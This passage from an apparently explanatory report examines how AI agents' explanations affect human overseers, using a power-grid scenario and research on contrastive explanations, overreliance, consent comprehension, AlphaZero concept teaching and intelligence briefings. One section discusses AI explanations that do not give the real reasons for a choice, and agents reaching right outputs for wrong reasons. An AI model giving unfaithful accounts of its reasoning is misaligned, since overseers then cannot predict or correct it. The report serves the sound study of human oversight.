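Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on a task that involves a learnable skill. Participants read a description of a fictional person and chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62, isn't very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed every reason why pilates suits her. The contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, then explained only that pilates does more for flexibility.

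The researchers trained a model on earlier participants' choices to predict the wrong answer people were most likely to give, and used that answer as the foil. For comparison, some participants saw a random foil, and others chose first and then saw their answer compared with the AI's. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help (or none), then another five alone. The AI was right in 10 of the 14. The results cover 628 people, and the figures in the middle column are adjusted for performance on the first five tasks.

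| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random option | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely mistake taught people more than a one-sided explanation did. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of five. The advantage over contrasting the AI's choice with a random alternative was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise was usually a fairly reasonable choice, whereas in medicine a random alternative would often be absurd.

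The contrastive explanation didn't help people catch the AI's errors. Over-reliance was no lower than with the one-sided explanation. Across all the groups with AI help, people were right only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without help. Accuracy over the 14 tasks was also about the same with either explanation (56% and 58%). A contrastive message might therefore help the duty manager judge later requests better without helping them catch a bad request when they receive the message.

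Asking people to give their own answer first didn't reduce over-reliance either, though it had in earlier research. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the explanation was a direct argument against the answer the person had just given. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people also answered first, but the formula didn't include an argument against their estimate. If the agent asks the manager what they would do, supplying the missing fact may be better than arguing that they are wrong.

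The exercise experiment measured learning immediately, on one task, with members of the public. People who like to consider opposing views gained more from the contrast with a likely mistake than others did. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

An agent can also compare tonight's case with one the manager already knows. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, do this for models that predict a number by giving each factor a weight. Once someone has learned the weights for heart disease, the explanation for diabetes shows only how they change. Body mass index counts equally in both, for instance, while chest pain matters more for heart disease. The new list of weights is *Aw* + *b*, where *w* is the list already learned, and the method chooses *A* and *b* so that there are as few changes as possible to remember.

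In Wang and colleagues' user studies, this helped people understand the second model and recall its factors better than explaining it from scratch did, but it took more mental effort. The experiments with New York flats showed that people can understand what a model will predict and still not notice when it is wrong. Still, telling a manager "This is like the June request, except that the hospital has no backup power" would draw their attention to the right fact, provided they remember that request and understood it at the time.

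### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system makes no recommendation. It gives the evidence for and against each option, and the person forms a view and tests it against that evidence. For the grid request, it might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the whole district | The grid could lose any one line without a collapse | The hospital and 9,000 homes lose power |
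| Cut half the district | Fewer homes lose power | The loss of one particular line could still cause a collapse |
| Wait for the standby generator | Nobody loses power now | The loss of another line would probably cause a collapse |

This format includes the half-sized cut that the contrastive message left out, and it gives the manager no recommendation to accept without thinking. But the manager has to judge how likely a line is to fail, which the agent can probably estimate better.

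In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea of showing people what the AI had found but not what it had concluded. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it.

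The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, and people working alone did better. The table splits these sentences by whether the assistant was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
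| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Only the search results with quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with either the reasoning or the confidence score made people rely too much on the assistant. Search results without the quotations made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues also tried showing opposing arguments, one set for each verdict, which neither helped people nor misled them, perhaps because the display was twice as long as any other and people ignored it.

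In a later round, the same pool of people had become much better with practice at checking sentences alone, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A display that suits a new duty manager may therefore be wrong for the same person a year later.

The nearest equivalent for the grid agent is to show the manager the power station's reading, the log entry for the failed line and the hospital's last report, without giving the agent's own conclusion. This works only for evidence the manager can interpret, so it wouldn't help with the reactive margin. The agent also still chooses which evidence to show.

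Another option is for the agent to consult the manager only when it is unsure. Jain and colleagues kept the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took the majority vote of several people who had seen the quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere, because they chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. A control room also usually has one duty manager instead of a panel.

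*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked for the same benefit across a wider range of tasks and found much less. Combining the judgements of people and an AI raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so a perfect way of combining their answers could have added at most 8.9 points. Explanations face a similar limit on the grid if the manager's only role is to correct the agent's mistakes, because they can help only on evenings when the manager can spot a mistake.

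### When the agent picks the wrong contrast

A contrastive explanation depends on a guess about what the other person has in mind. The contrastive message above is written for a manager who is wondering about the harbour district and about waiting an hour. If the manager is instead wondering why anyone would cut power at a voltage of 96%, the message doesn't address their objection, and they may refuse a cut that the region needs.

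A wrong guess can also lead the manager to approve a mistake. Suppose that cutting the whole hospital district is worth +2, cutting half of it +4, and cutting the harbour district −3. The agent overrates the risk to one line, so it recommends the full cut. Its explanation of why it chose the hospital district rather than the harbour district is true and clear, but it compares only +2 with −3, so the manager approves the full cut without considering the half cut, worth +4.

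This happened by design in the exercise experiment. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most likely human mistake and compared it with the next most likely one, so anyone who chose between those two exercises was certain to be wrong. Over-reliance was no higher than with one-sided explanations, so there is no sign that the bad contrast did extra harm, but it didn't prompt people to look for a third option either. Buçinca and colleagues think contrasts would have reduced over-reliance more if the foil had sometimes been the better choice, and they leave this to future work.

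A personal model of the manager could improve the guess. Buçinca and colleagues used one model of the average participant, although people's choices varied widely. But a model trained on the manager's past decisions would be least reliable on an unusual evening, and it wouldn't account for what someone had just told the manager about the hospital's generator. Simple rules would help even without such a model. The agent could always compare its proposal with doing nothing and with the smallest cut it had considered, then ask whether the manager had another option in mind.

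### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can answer the manager's question without giving the reasons the agent acted on. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it gives those reasons. An honest agent can give an unfaithful explanation by mistake, because it can produce a sensible account of its choice without having access to what caused the choice.

Several of these experiments show that people respond to reasons that played no part in the AI's answer. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote the arguments themselves with the help of a preparation book, including arguments for wrong answers. The AI's choices didn't depend on these arguments, but people were more likely to accept its mistakes after reading them. In the exercise experiment, the researchers planted the AI's mistakes and a language model explained them in convincing prose, so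 the explanations could not have given the real reasons for the mistakes.

The formula for New York flats was completely faithful because it was the entire calculation behind each price. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw it were worse at correcting the overpriced flat unless they had a warning. A faithful explanation therefore doesn't necessarily help people catch errors, and people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how convincing it sounds.

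The problem extends to systems that act on their own. Dhanorkar and colleagues, summarising other research, list mismatches between reasoning and action among the known flaws of AI-written code. They also note that some agents produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so someone who checks only the result will miss the fault.

The grid company could test its agent's explanations in simulation. If the agent says it chose the hospital district because the nearby generator is at its limit, engineers can rerun the evening with that generator at half load and nothing else changed. If the agent still proposes the same cut, the stated reason probably didn't determine its choice. The test isn't conclusive, because the agent may have had two reasons that were each enough, and removing one would then change nothing. Engineers would have to vary the reasons together as well as one at a time, and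 the number of combinations doubles with each reason they add.

Checkable claims are useful even when an explanation isn't faithful. If independent checks confirm the danger and the effect of the cut, the manager has good grounds to approve the cut, whatever led the agent to propose it. But the manager can't use an unfaithful explanation to predict what the agent will propose next time, because that depends on the agent's real reasons.

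## How to measure whether an explanation gave the overseer usable knowledge

Even if engineers establish that the grid agent's stated reasons are its real ones, they don't know what the duty manager can do after reading them. The manager needs decision-relevant knowledge, meaning knowledge that lets them approve good proposals and refuse bad ones more often than before. Researchers measure what an explanation achieves in several ways, most of which don't measure this knowledge. The table gives an example of each for a request to cut power.

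| Measure | Question for the duty manager | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand why the cut is needed? | The manager only feels that they understand |
| Recall | What have you just read about reactive power? | They can repeat the message but not use it |
| Predicting the system's output | Which district will the agent propose to cut? | They know the agent's habits but not its mistakes |
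| Counterfactual prediction | Would the agent still propose this cut if the nearby generator were at half load? | They know how the agent reasons but not whether it is right |
| Catching planted errors | Do you approve this request? (It is a bad one.) | They refuse everything |
| Later unaided performance | A month later, with no explanation: is a cut right on this evening? | They learned it somewhere else |

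### The feeling of having understood

A company can easily collect overseers' ratings of their own understanding by adding one question below the "approve" button. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that such ratings can mislead. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

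People believe they can explain things in more detail than they actually can, which researchers call the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Voltage collapse is a mechanism, so the duty manager's rating of their own understanding is likely to be least reliable on the part of the message that is hardest to convey.

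The question's wording may contribute to the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I operate it?", as when someone is pairing a phone with a speaker. In that sense, a manager who knows when to approve a cut could truthfully say they understand how it works. "Could you explain, step by step, why the voltage would keep falling?" is less likely to be understood that way.

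Self-ratings can also fail to distinguish a correct explanation from a wrong one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, randomly assigned 149 physics learners, most of whom knew little about the subject, to one of two videos about force. One video was correct, while the other taught two common misconceptions, that a moving object stores force and that it needs a force to keep moving. The videos were about equally long and equally easy to follow. Learners who saw the wrong video believed just as strongly that they had understood, but they had more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas afterwards.

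The misconceptions fit everyday experience, since a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling. The belief that a grid is safe while its voltage looks normal is appealing for the same reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding may grow when people believe they could easily get the answer from a search engine or an AI, or when they trust the source too much. If so, a manager with a helpful agent on the screen might overrate their understanding more than one with a printed manual.

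### What patients take in before they consent

Medicine has the longest record of testing whether people understood what they agreed to. Before joining a clinical trial, patients must be told its purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that had tested 135 groups of participants or, in some cases, their parents.

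| Element | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Nature of the study | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

People best understood points that one sentence can convey, such as that they may leave the trial, and least understood placebos and randomisation, which are unfamiliar concepts to many patients. This fits the distinction between missing facts and missing concepts only roughly, because the studies varied a great deal and the true share of people who understood randomisation could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 63%.

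The way researchers asked also affected the results. Two thirds of participants counted as understanding the risks, but little more than half could name one. Participants scored lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones about the study's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw. Tam and colleagues think multiple choice may overstate understanding, because people pick from a few answers instead of explaining in their own words. Participants tested later were also less likely to name a risk. A grid company could therefore overestimate its managers' understanding if it gave them a multiple-choice test straight after the message.

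Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in the understanding of any element over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its limit, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may have put in too little effort, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect a gain. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' understanding of the basic elements as limited.

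*Interventions to improve research participants' understanding in informed consent for research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) concluded that multimedia and improved consent forms had only limited success, and that the most effective method available was to have a member of the study team or a neutral educator spend more time talking with each participant. According to a summary in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, only three of the review's 12 multimedia trials found an improvement. Six of the 15 trials of improved forms did, but five of those six were of limited quality. In *Study needed on consent process*, a news report on the review, Emanuel said that an ethics board should answer a proposal to make a video by asking for a test of whether it works.

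*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 methods tested in randomised trials and found improved forms and longer discussions to be among the most effective. In one of the trials, a telephone conversation with a cancer nurse raised patients' scores from 66% to 83% about a week later.

A long conversation with an AI agent costs far less than one with a nurse, but it may not be as valuable as one with a neutral educator. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI persuaded people of wrong answers almost as readily as right ones.

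Consent research tests what patients know, not whether they choose well, because two patients who understand a trial equally well can reasonably make different choices. It therefore can't show how much decisions improve when people understand more. For a power cut, however, engineers can simulate evenings on which one answer is right.

### Asking people to say it back

In teach-back, a clinician asks a patient to restate in their own words what they heard, corrects anything missing or wrong, and asks again. Unlike a quiz such as Schulman's, teach-back requires the patient to produce the account instead of recognising it.

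It has modest support from trials of a related method, in which staff ask scripted questions and correct the answers. Nishimura and colleagues list two such comparisons among patients with mental illness. Scores were 68% and 67% with the questions and 57% without them, but the trials had only 24 and 32 patients, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a review of consent near the end of life, notes that simple procedures such as corrective feedback can improve comprehension.

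Suppose the agent asks the duty manager to restate the case for the cut, and the manager writes, "We are short of reactive power, which has to come from nearby, so we cut the district near the substation." This is correct, but almost word for word what the agent sent. A better test of understanding would be a follow-up such as "The harbour district has no hospital. Why not cut there?", which the manager can answer only by using the idea that reactive power has to come from nearby. Similarly, if the final test repeats questions the agent has already corrected, managers can improve their scores by memorising the answers.

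Teach-back may also help the manager judge their own understanding. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism but recognise this when they try. If the manager finds they can't explain why the neighbouring region's power won't help, they have a good reason to ring the engineer.

### Predicting the agent

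A manager may predict an agent's proposals accurately while understanding very little about the agent. If the agent proposes the hospital district on nine evenings out of ten, a manager who always guesses that district will be right 90% of the time.

Counterfactual questions are harder to answer by habit. The tester changes one fact, such as the load on the nearby generator, and asks whether the agent would still make the same proposal. To answer correctly, the manager must know which facts the agent's choice depends on. This knowledge helps the manager decide when to rely on the agent. The tester can get the correct answers from the same reruns that test the agent's stated reasons.

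Both tests measure knowledge of the agent rather than of the grid, and being able to predict the output of the formula for New York flats didn't help people correct the formula's biggest mistake. The tester can get closer to the decision the manager has to make by asking whether the cut would still be right, instead of whether the agent would still propose it.

### Approval and discrimination

Checking whether overseers catch planted errors is the most direct test, provided that the tester also includes good proposals, because an overseer who rejects every proposal catches every error. The useful measure is the share of good proposals the overseer approves minus the share of bad proposals they approve. The figures below are invented and cover three groups of overseers.

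| What overseers receive | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare request | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| An explanation | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| A list of checkable facts | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The explanation raises approval of good requests, but it raises approval of bad ones more. If half the requests are bad, overseers without help approve 60% of requests and decide correctly 60% of the time. With the explanation, they approve 85% and decide correctly 55% of the time. With the list of facts, they approve 55% and decide correctly 75% of the time. A company that judged messages by how often overseers approved would choose the explanation.

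Counting correct decisions can also favour the wrong message if most requests are good. Suppose only one request in ten is bad and the approval rates stay the same. Overseers are then right 68% of the time with the bare request, 83% with the explanation and 79% with the list. The explanation now scores highest, but an overseer who approved everything would be right 90% of the time.

This holds more generally. Let *g* be the share of requests that are good, and let approving a good one be worth 1 and approving a bad one cost *L*. The average value of a decision is then

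*g* × (share of good requests approved) − (1 − *g*) × *L* × (share of bad requests approved).

With the figures in the table, the explanation is better than the list only if *g*/(1 − *g*) is greater than 5*L*. But approving everything is better than the explanation whenever *g*/(1 − *g*) is greater than 2*L*. So whenever the explanation is better than the list, the company would do even better by approving everything without asking the overseer.

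The gap has a weakness of its own, because it depends partly on how willing people are to say yes. Psychologists often separate willingness from judgement with a simple model. Each request gives the overseer an impression of its quality, with some random error, and the overseer approves if the impression is above a threshold. The ability to tell good requests from bad is

*d′* = *z*(share of good requests approved) − *z*(share of bad requests approved),

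where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, *d′* is 0.52 for the bare request, 0.44 for the explanation and 1.37 for the list. An overseer with the bare request who simply became more lenient, until they approved 90% of good requests, would also approve about 78% of bad ones. So most of the harm from the explanation in this example comes from making overseers more willing to approve, and only a little from making them worse judges.

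In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 was tested alongside the human advisers and showed a similar pattern. It won more agreement, but the gap was smaller.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An explanation that doesn't affect the current decision might still teach the overseer something useful for later ones. One ambitious test of this used AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level without human knowledge of the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

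They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that separates the two, which they found by solving

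minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the continuation.

Here *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is its activity in a worse one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small makes most of those numbers zero, which removes irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality was reversed.

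This produced many candidates, some familiar and others useful in only one position. To find out which were teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student learned much more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, including any the student already knew, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

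The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always matched it more closely, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

The grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, they each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They were never given a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

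| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and planned to retreat it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. On puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster improved from zero correct answers out of four to two.

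Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. By our calculation, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.3, given eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. The result is still evidence of learning, but weaker evidence than the published standard error implies.

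There was also no control group. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, so the final test should not have been easier on average, but with four puzzles per concept it could still have been easier by chance. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's moves may have primed the players to look for strange ideas in general, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible. To check, a second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's continuations in random positions, as in the paper's test on the student network, and then take the same final test.

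A study of four exceptional learners can show that some of a superior system's knowledge is teachable to somebody, but not how often such teaching works. People who already know the subject so well are also a poor guide to what a duty manager could learn. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that other learners may need other teaching methods.

The study does show that words aren't always necessary. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, but the players could still use some of the concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why description is hard. In another grandmaster-strength chess program, the early layers of the network represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the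 deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, did so with only 50 to 65%. A grid agent might likewise teach a manager more by showing 12 past evenings and their outcomes than by writing a paragraph on reactive power, as long as someone tests the manager on new evenings afterwards.

### Learning from an AI and learning about it

An explanation that teaches people the subject may not help them use the AI's advice. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) had 288 people repeatedly predict house prices with a model's help. The experiment separated learning from the AI, which improves a person's own later decisions, from learning about the AI, which helps the person give its advice the right weight.

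Participants learned most from models that showed their rules, especially simple rules with few factors. But models that hid their rules, or showed more complex ones, did more to stop people from wrongly discounting good advice. Participants who were weak at the task made the best joint decisions with a moderately complex model that showed its rules. Those who were good at it did best with a model that hid its rules, because they had less to learn from the model and their main fault was ignoring it too often.

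A company that tested only joint decisions might therefore give its most skilled managers an agent that explains nothing. That could be sensible if the agent is usually better than they are, but the managers would miss lessons they might have learned from a transparent agent, which could matter when the agent is wrong. Ignoring advice too often also gives some protection against bad advice, so the benefit of breaking the habit depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

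### A trial of the grid query

The grid company could test its messages with a randomised trial on simulated evenings. The participants should be administrators who resemble the duty manager. Everyone would see the proposed cut, the voltage and a map of the grid, and have five minutes to approve or refuse. The company would then randomly give each participant one of three texts of equal length:

- an explanation of why the cut is needed,
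- a list of checkable facts, with the person to ring about each,
- a control text of true information about the grid that has no bearing on the decision, such as how the company maintains its substations.

The control text accounts for length, since a longer message might make a request look more carefully prepared, whatever the message says. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer matched their two videos for the same reason. All three groups should also have a telephone directory and someone to answer their calls. Otherwise, the group with the list might do better only because it could make calls.

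Each participant would judge six requests, three of them bad. Each bad request would be paired with a good one that differs in a single fact, and no participant would see both requests in a pair. Since the agent is honest, the bad requests must come from errors or missing information.

| Fault in the bad request | The good twin | Who could notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's backup generator is away, which the agent doesn't know | The generator is in place | Someone who thinks to ask the hospital |
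| The district is too far from the shortage, because the agent's map is out of date | The district is close enough | Someone who has absorbed why reactive power must come from nearby |
| A faulty sensor has led the agent to think a generator is at its limit | The sensor is right | Someone who rings the power station |

If the trial included only one kind of fault, one text could do better just because it suited that fault. The list might do best on the faulty sensor and the explanation on the distant district. The company should report the gap for each kind of fault as well as overall.

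With the invented figures above, the study would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20 to 50 would take only about 25 per group. A small pilot could therefore detect a very good message but would probably miss one that does moderate harm. Both sample sizes assume that every decision is independent, which is only roughly true.

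A month later, the same people would judge new evenings with none of the three texts. Some evenings would have familiar causes and others new ones, because in the circuit-wiring study, novices taught by experts showed their advantage only on a different task. Participants shouldn't learn how they did until after this test, because real duty managers seldom get such feedback. The list of facts might produce the largest gap on the first day but no lasting benefit, while the explanation might produce a smaller gap at first but a lasting benefit. The company should decide beforehand which result matters more. The first-day result probably matters more if a manager sees two such requests a year, but a manager who sees one every week has more use for the lasting benefit.

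The trial should also record self-ratings and recall as secondary results. If either predicts the gap, the company could use it as a quick check on later messages.

A trial in which half the requests are bad will make people more suspicious than they would be at work. If only one request in 20 were bad, each participant would have to judge 60 requests to see three bad ones, which would take five hours at five minutes each. A practical compromise is to run the main trial with equal numbers of good and bad requests, then plant an occasional bad request in the managers' regular simulator training, where they have no particular reason to expect one.

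## Case records of intelligence analysts and engineers briefing decision-makers

Governments seldom test ministers by planting bad proposals in their briefings, so most of the evidence on high-level decisions comes from inquiries into briefings that had already gone wrong. Like the grid agent, intelligence analysts and engineers know a subject in detail and have a page or a few minutes to describe it to someone with the authority to act. In several well-documented cases, specialists who appear to have been honest wrote something they could defend, but the person in charge came away with a different idea of the danger.

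### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent answered about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, whose answers ranged between about 20-to-80 and 80-to-20.

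The board members had worked on the text and approved it together without noticing that they disagreed. It was the 29th estimate since the office opened, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing only on the wording. A follow-up estimate later that year repeated the phrase.

How much harm a phrase like "serious possibility" does depends on the decision. Suppose a grid collapse would do 10 units of damage and a power cut that prevents it would do 1. The cut is right whenever the probability of a collapse is above 10%, so a manager who reads the phrase as 20% and one who reads it as 80% both approve. If the cut would do 5 units of damage, the threshold is 50%, so the first manager refuses and the second approves.

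Kent wanted his colleagues to use a few phrases with fixed meanings. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writers on such uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. He accepted their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period that found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

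### A "fair chance" in Cuba

Early in 1961, the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and help overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, reviewed the plan for the defence secretary. General David Gray briefed them on it for 20 minutes on 3 February, and in an evaluation dated the same day they gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success".

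Long after the invasion had failed, Gray said that the phrase stood for odds of about three to one against, but the evaluation contains no odds to check this against. President Kennedy seems to have taken the phrase as encouragement. In April, some 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Kennedy School of Government teaching case, reports that Kennedy refused to send American forces to rescue them, knowing that they would be killed or captured.

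The Joint Chiefs had disclosed the plan's weaknesses. They wrote that its supply arrangements were "marginal at best" and would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. The exiles had no training in amphibious landings, and only 18 of the 826 people in their ground force were assigned to logistics. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The Joint Chiefs had also based their view of the exiles' fighting ability on second- and third-hand reports.

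"Fair chance" combined the likelihood that Cubans would rise up with the likelihood that the invasion would succeed if they did, which a president could have considered separately. To use invented figures, suppose an uprising had a 30% chance, and the invasion had an 80% chance of succeeding with an uprising and no chance without one. The overall chance of success would be 24%, close to the odds Gray remembered. Readers could do little with "fair chance" except accept it or ask what it meant. If they had seen the two probabilities, they could have asked other people about the likelihood of an uprising, since generals were not the only experts on that question.

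In the evaluation's annex, the Joint Chiefs expected the force to land and, if necessary, join the guerrillas. They applied "fair chance", the best-known phrase about the invasion, only to the part of the mission that depended on popular support. They were also judging an earlier plan, to land near the town of Trinidad. The CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs in March.

### One judgement about Iraqi weapons

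In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated the size of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile in a classified National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Each time somebody restated this judgement, they left out some of the support for it.

| Version | What readers were told | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A footnote in the Estimate | At least 100 tons, inferred from raw materials, production capacity and Iraqi motives, with a practical upper limit of 500 | A plain statement that no report had described a stockpile of this size |
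| The Estimate's Key Judgments | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500 | How the analysts had reached the figures |
| The CIA's public white paper, October 2002 | Gaps in Iraq's accounts and its production capabilities "strongly suggest" a stockpile | The admission that there was little specific information |
| Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, February 2003 | A conservative estimate of between 100 and 500 tons | The difference between "probably" and "possibly" |

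The footnote's wording comes from the chapter *Although We Have Little Specific Information on Iraq's CW Stockpile* in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The footnote already used the word "conservative", but to describe the estimates of materials and capacity behind the lower figure. By the time of Powell's speech, the word described the whole range. The committee concluded that the figures were an analytical judgement, not based on reports of a stockpile that large. After the invasion, inspectors found no substantial stockpile.

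The white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was the unclassified version of the Estimate, but it left out most uses of "we judge" and "we assess". The Senate committee found that this turned many assessments into statements of fact and misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* adds that the committee found the paper omitted dissents and, in one case, included threatening language that was not in the classified version.

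Some of the smaller changes show how a summary can alter a claim while staying close to the original. In the Estimate, the analysts judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. The white paper changed this to "Baghdad hides large portions" of them, which turned a remark about the limits of the analysts' knowledge into an accusation against Iraq. The analysts had also assessed that Iraq had resumed production of four named chemical agents. The white paper stated as fact that Iraq had resumed production, "probably including" those four, so the only doubt left was about which agents Iraq was making.

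The white paper also left out named dissents. The Air Force's intelligence director, whose service presumably had expertise in drones, disagreed that Iraq was developing them mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the white paper learned only that "most analysts" believed the drones were probably for biological weapons, not who disagreed or why. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted 40 caveats or conditions in the parts of the Estimate that the government released in 2003, and found that other publications and statements had usually dropped them.

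In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 compared the government's public dossier on Iraq with the intelligence assessments behind it. It found that the dossier did not include the assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was, which gave readers the impression that the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. The review concluded that this claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what kind of weapon it was thought to concern. The analysts believed it referred to battlefield munitions, and a reader who imagined long-range missiles would have had a very different idea of the threat.

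### Errors that came before the summary

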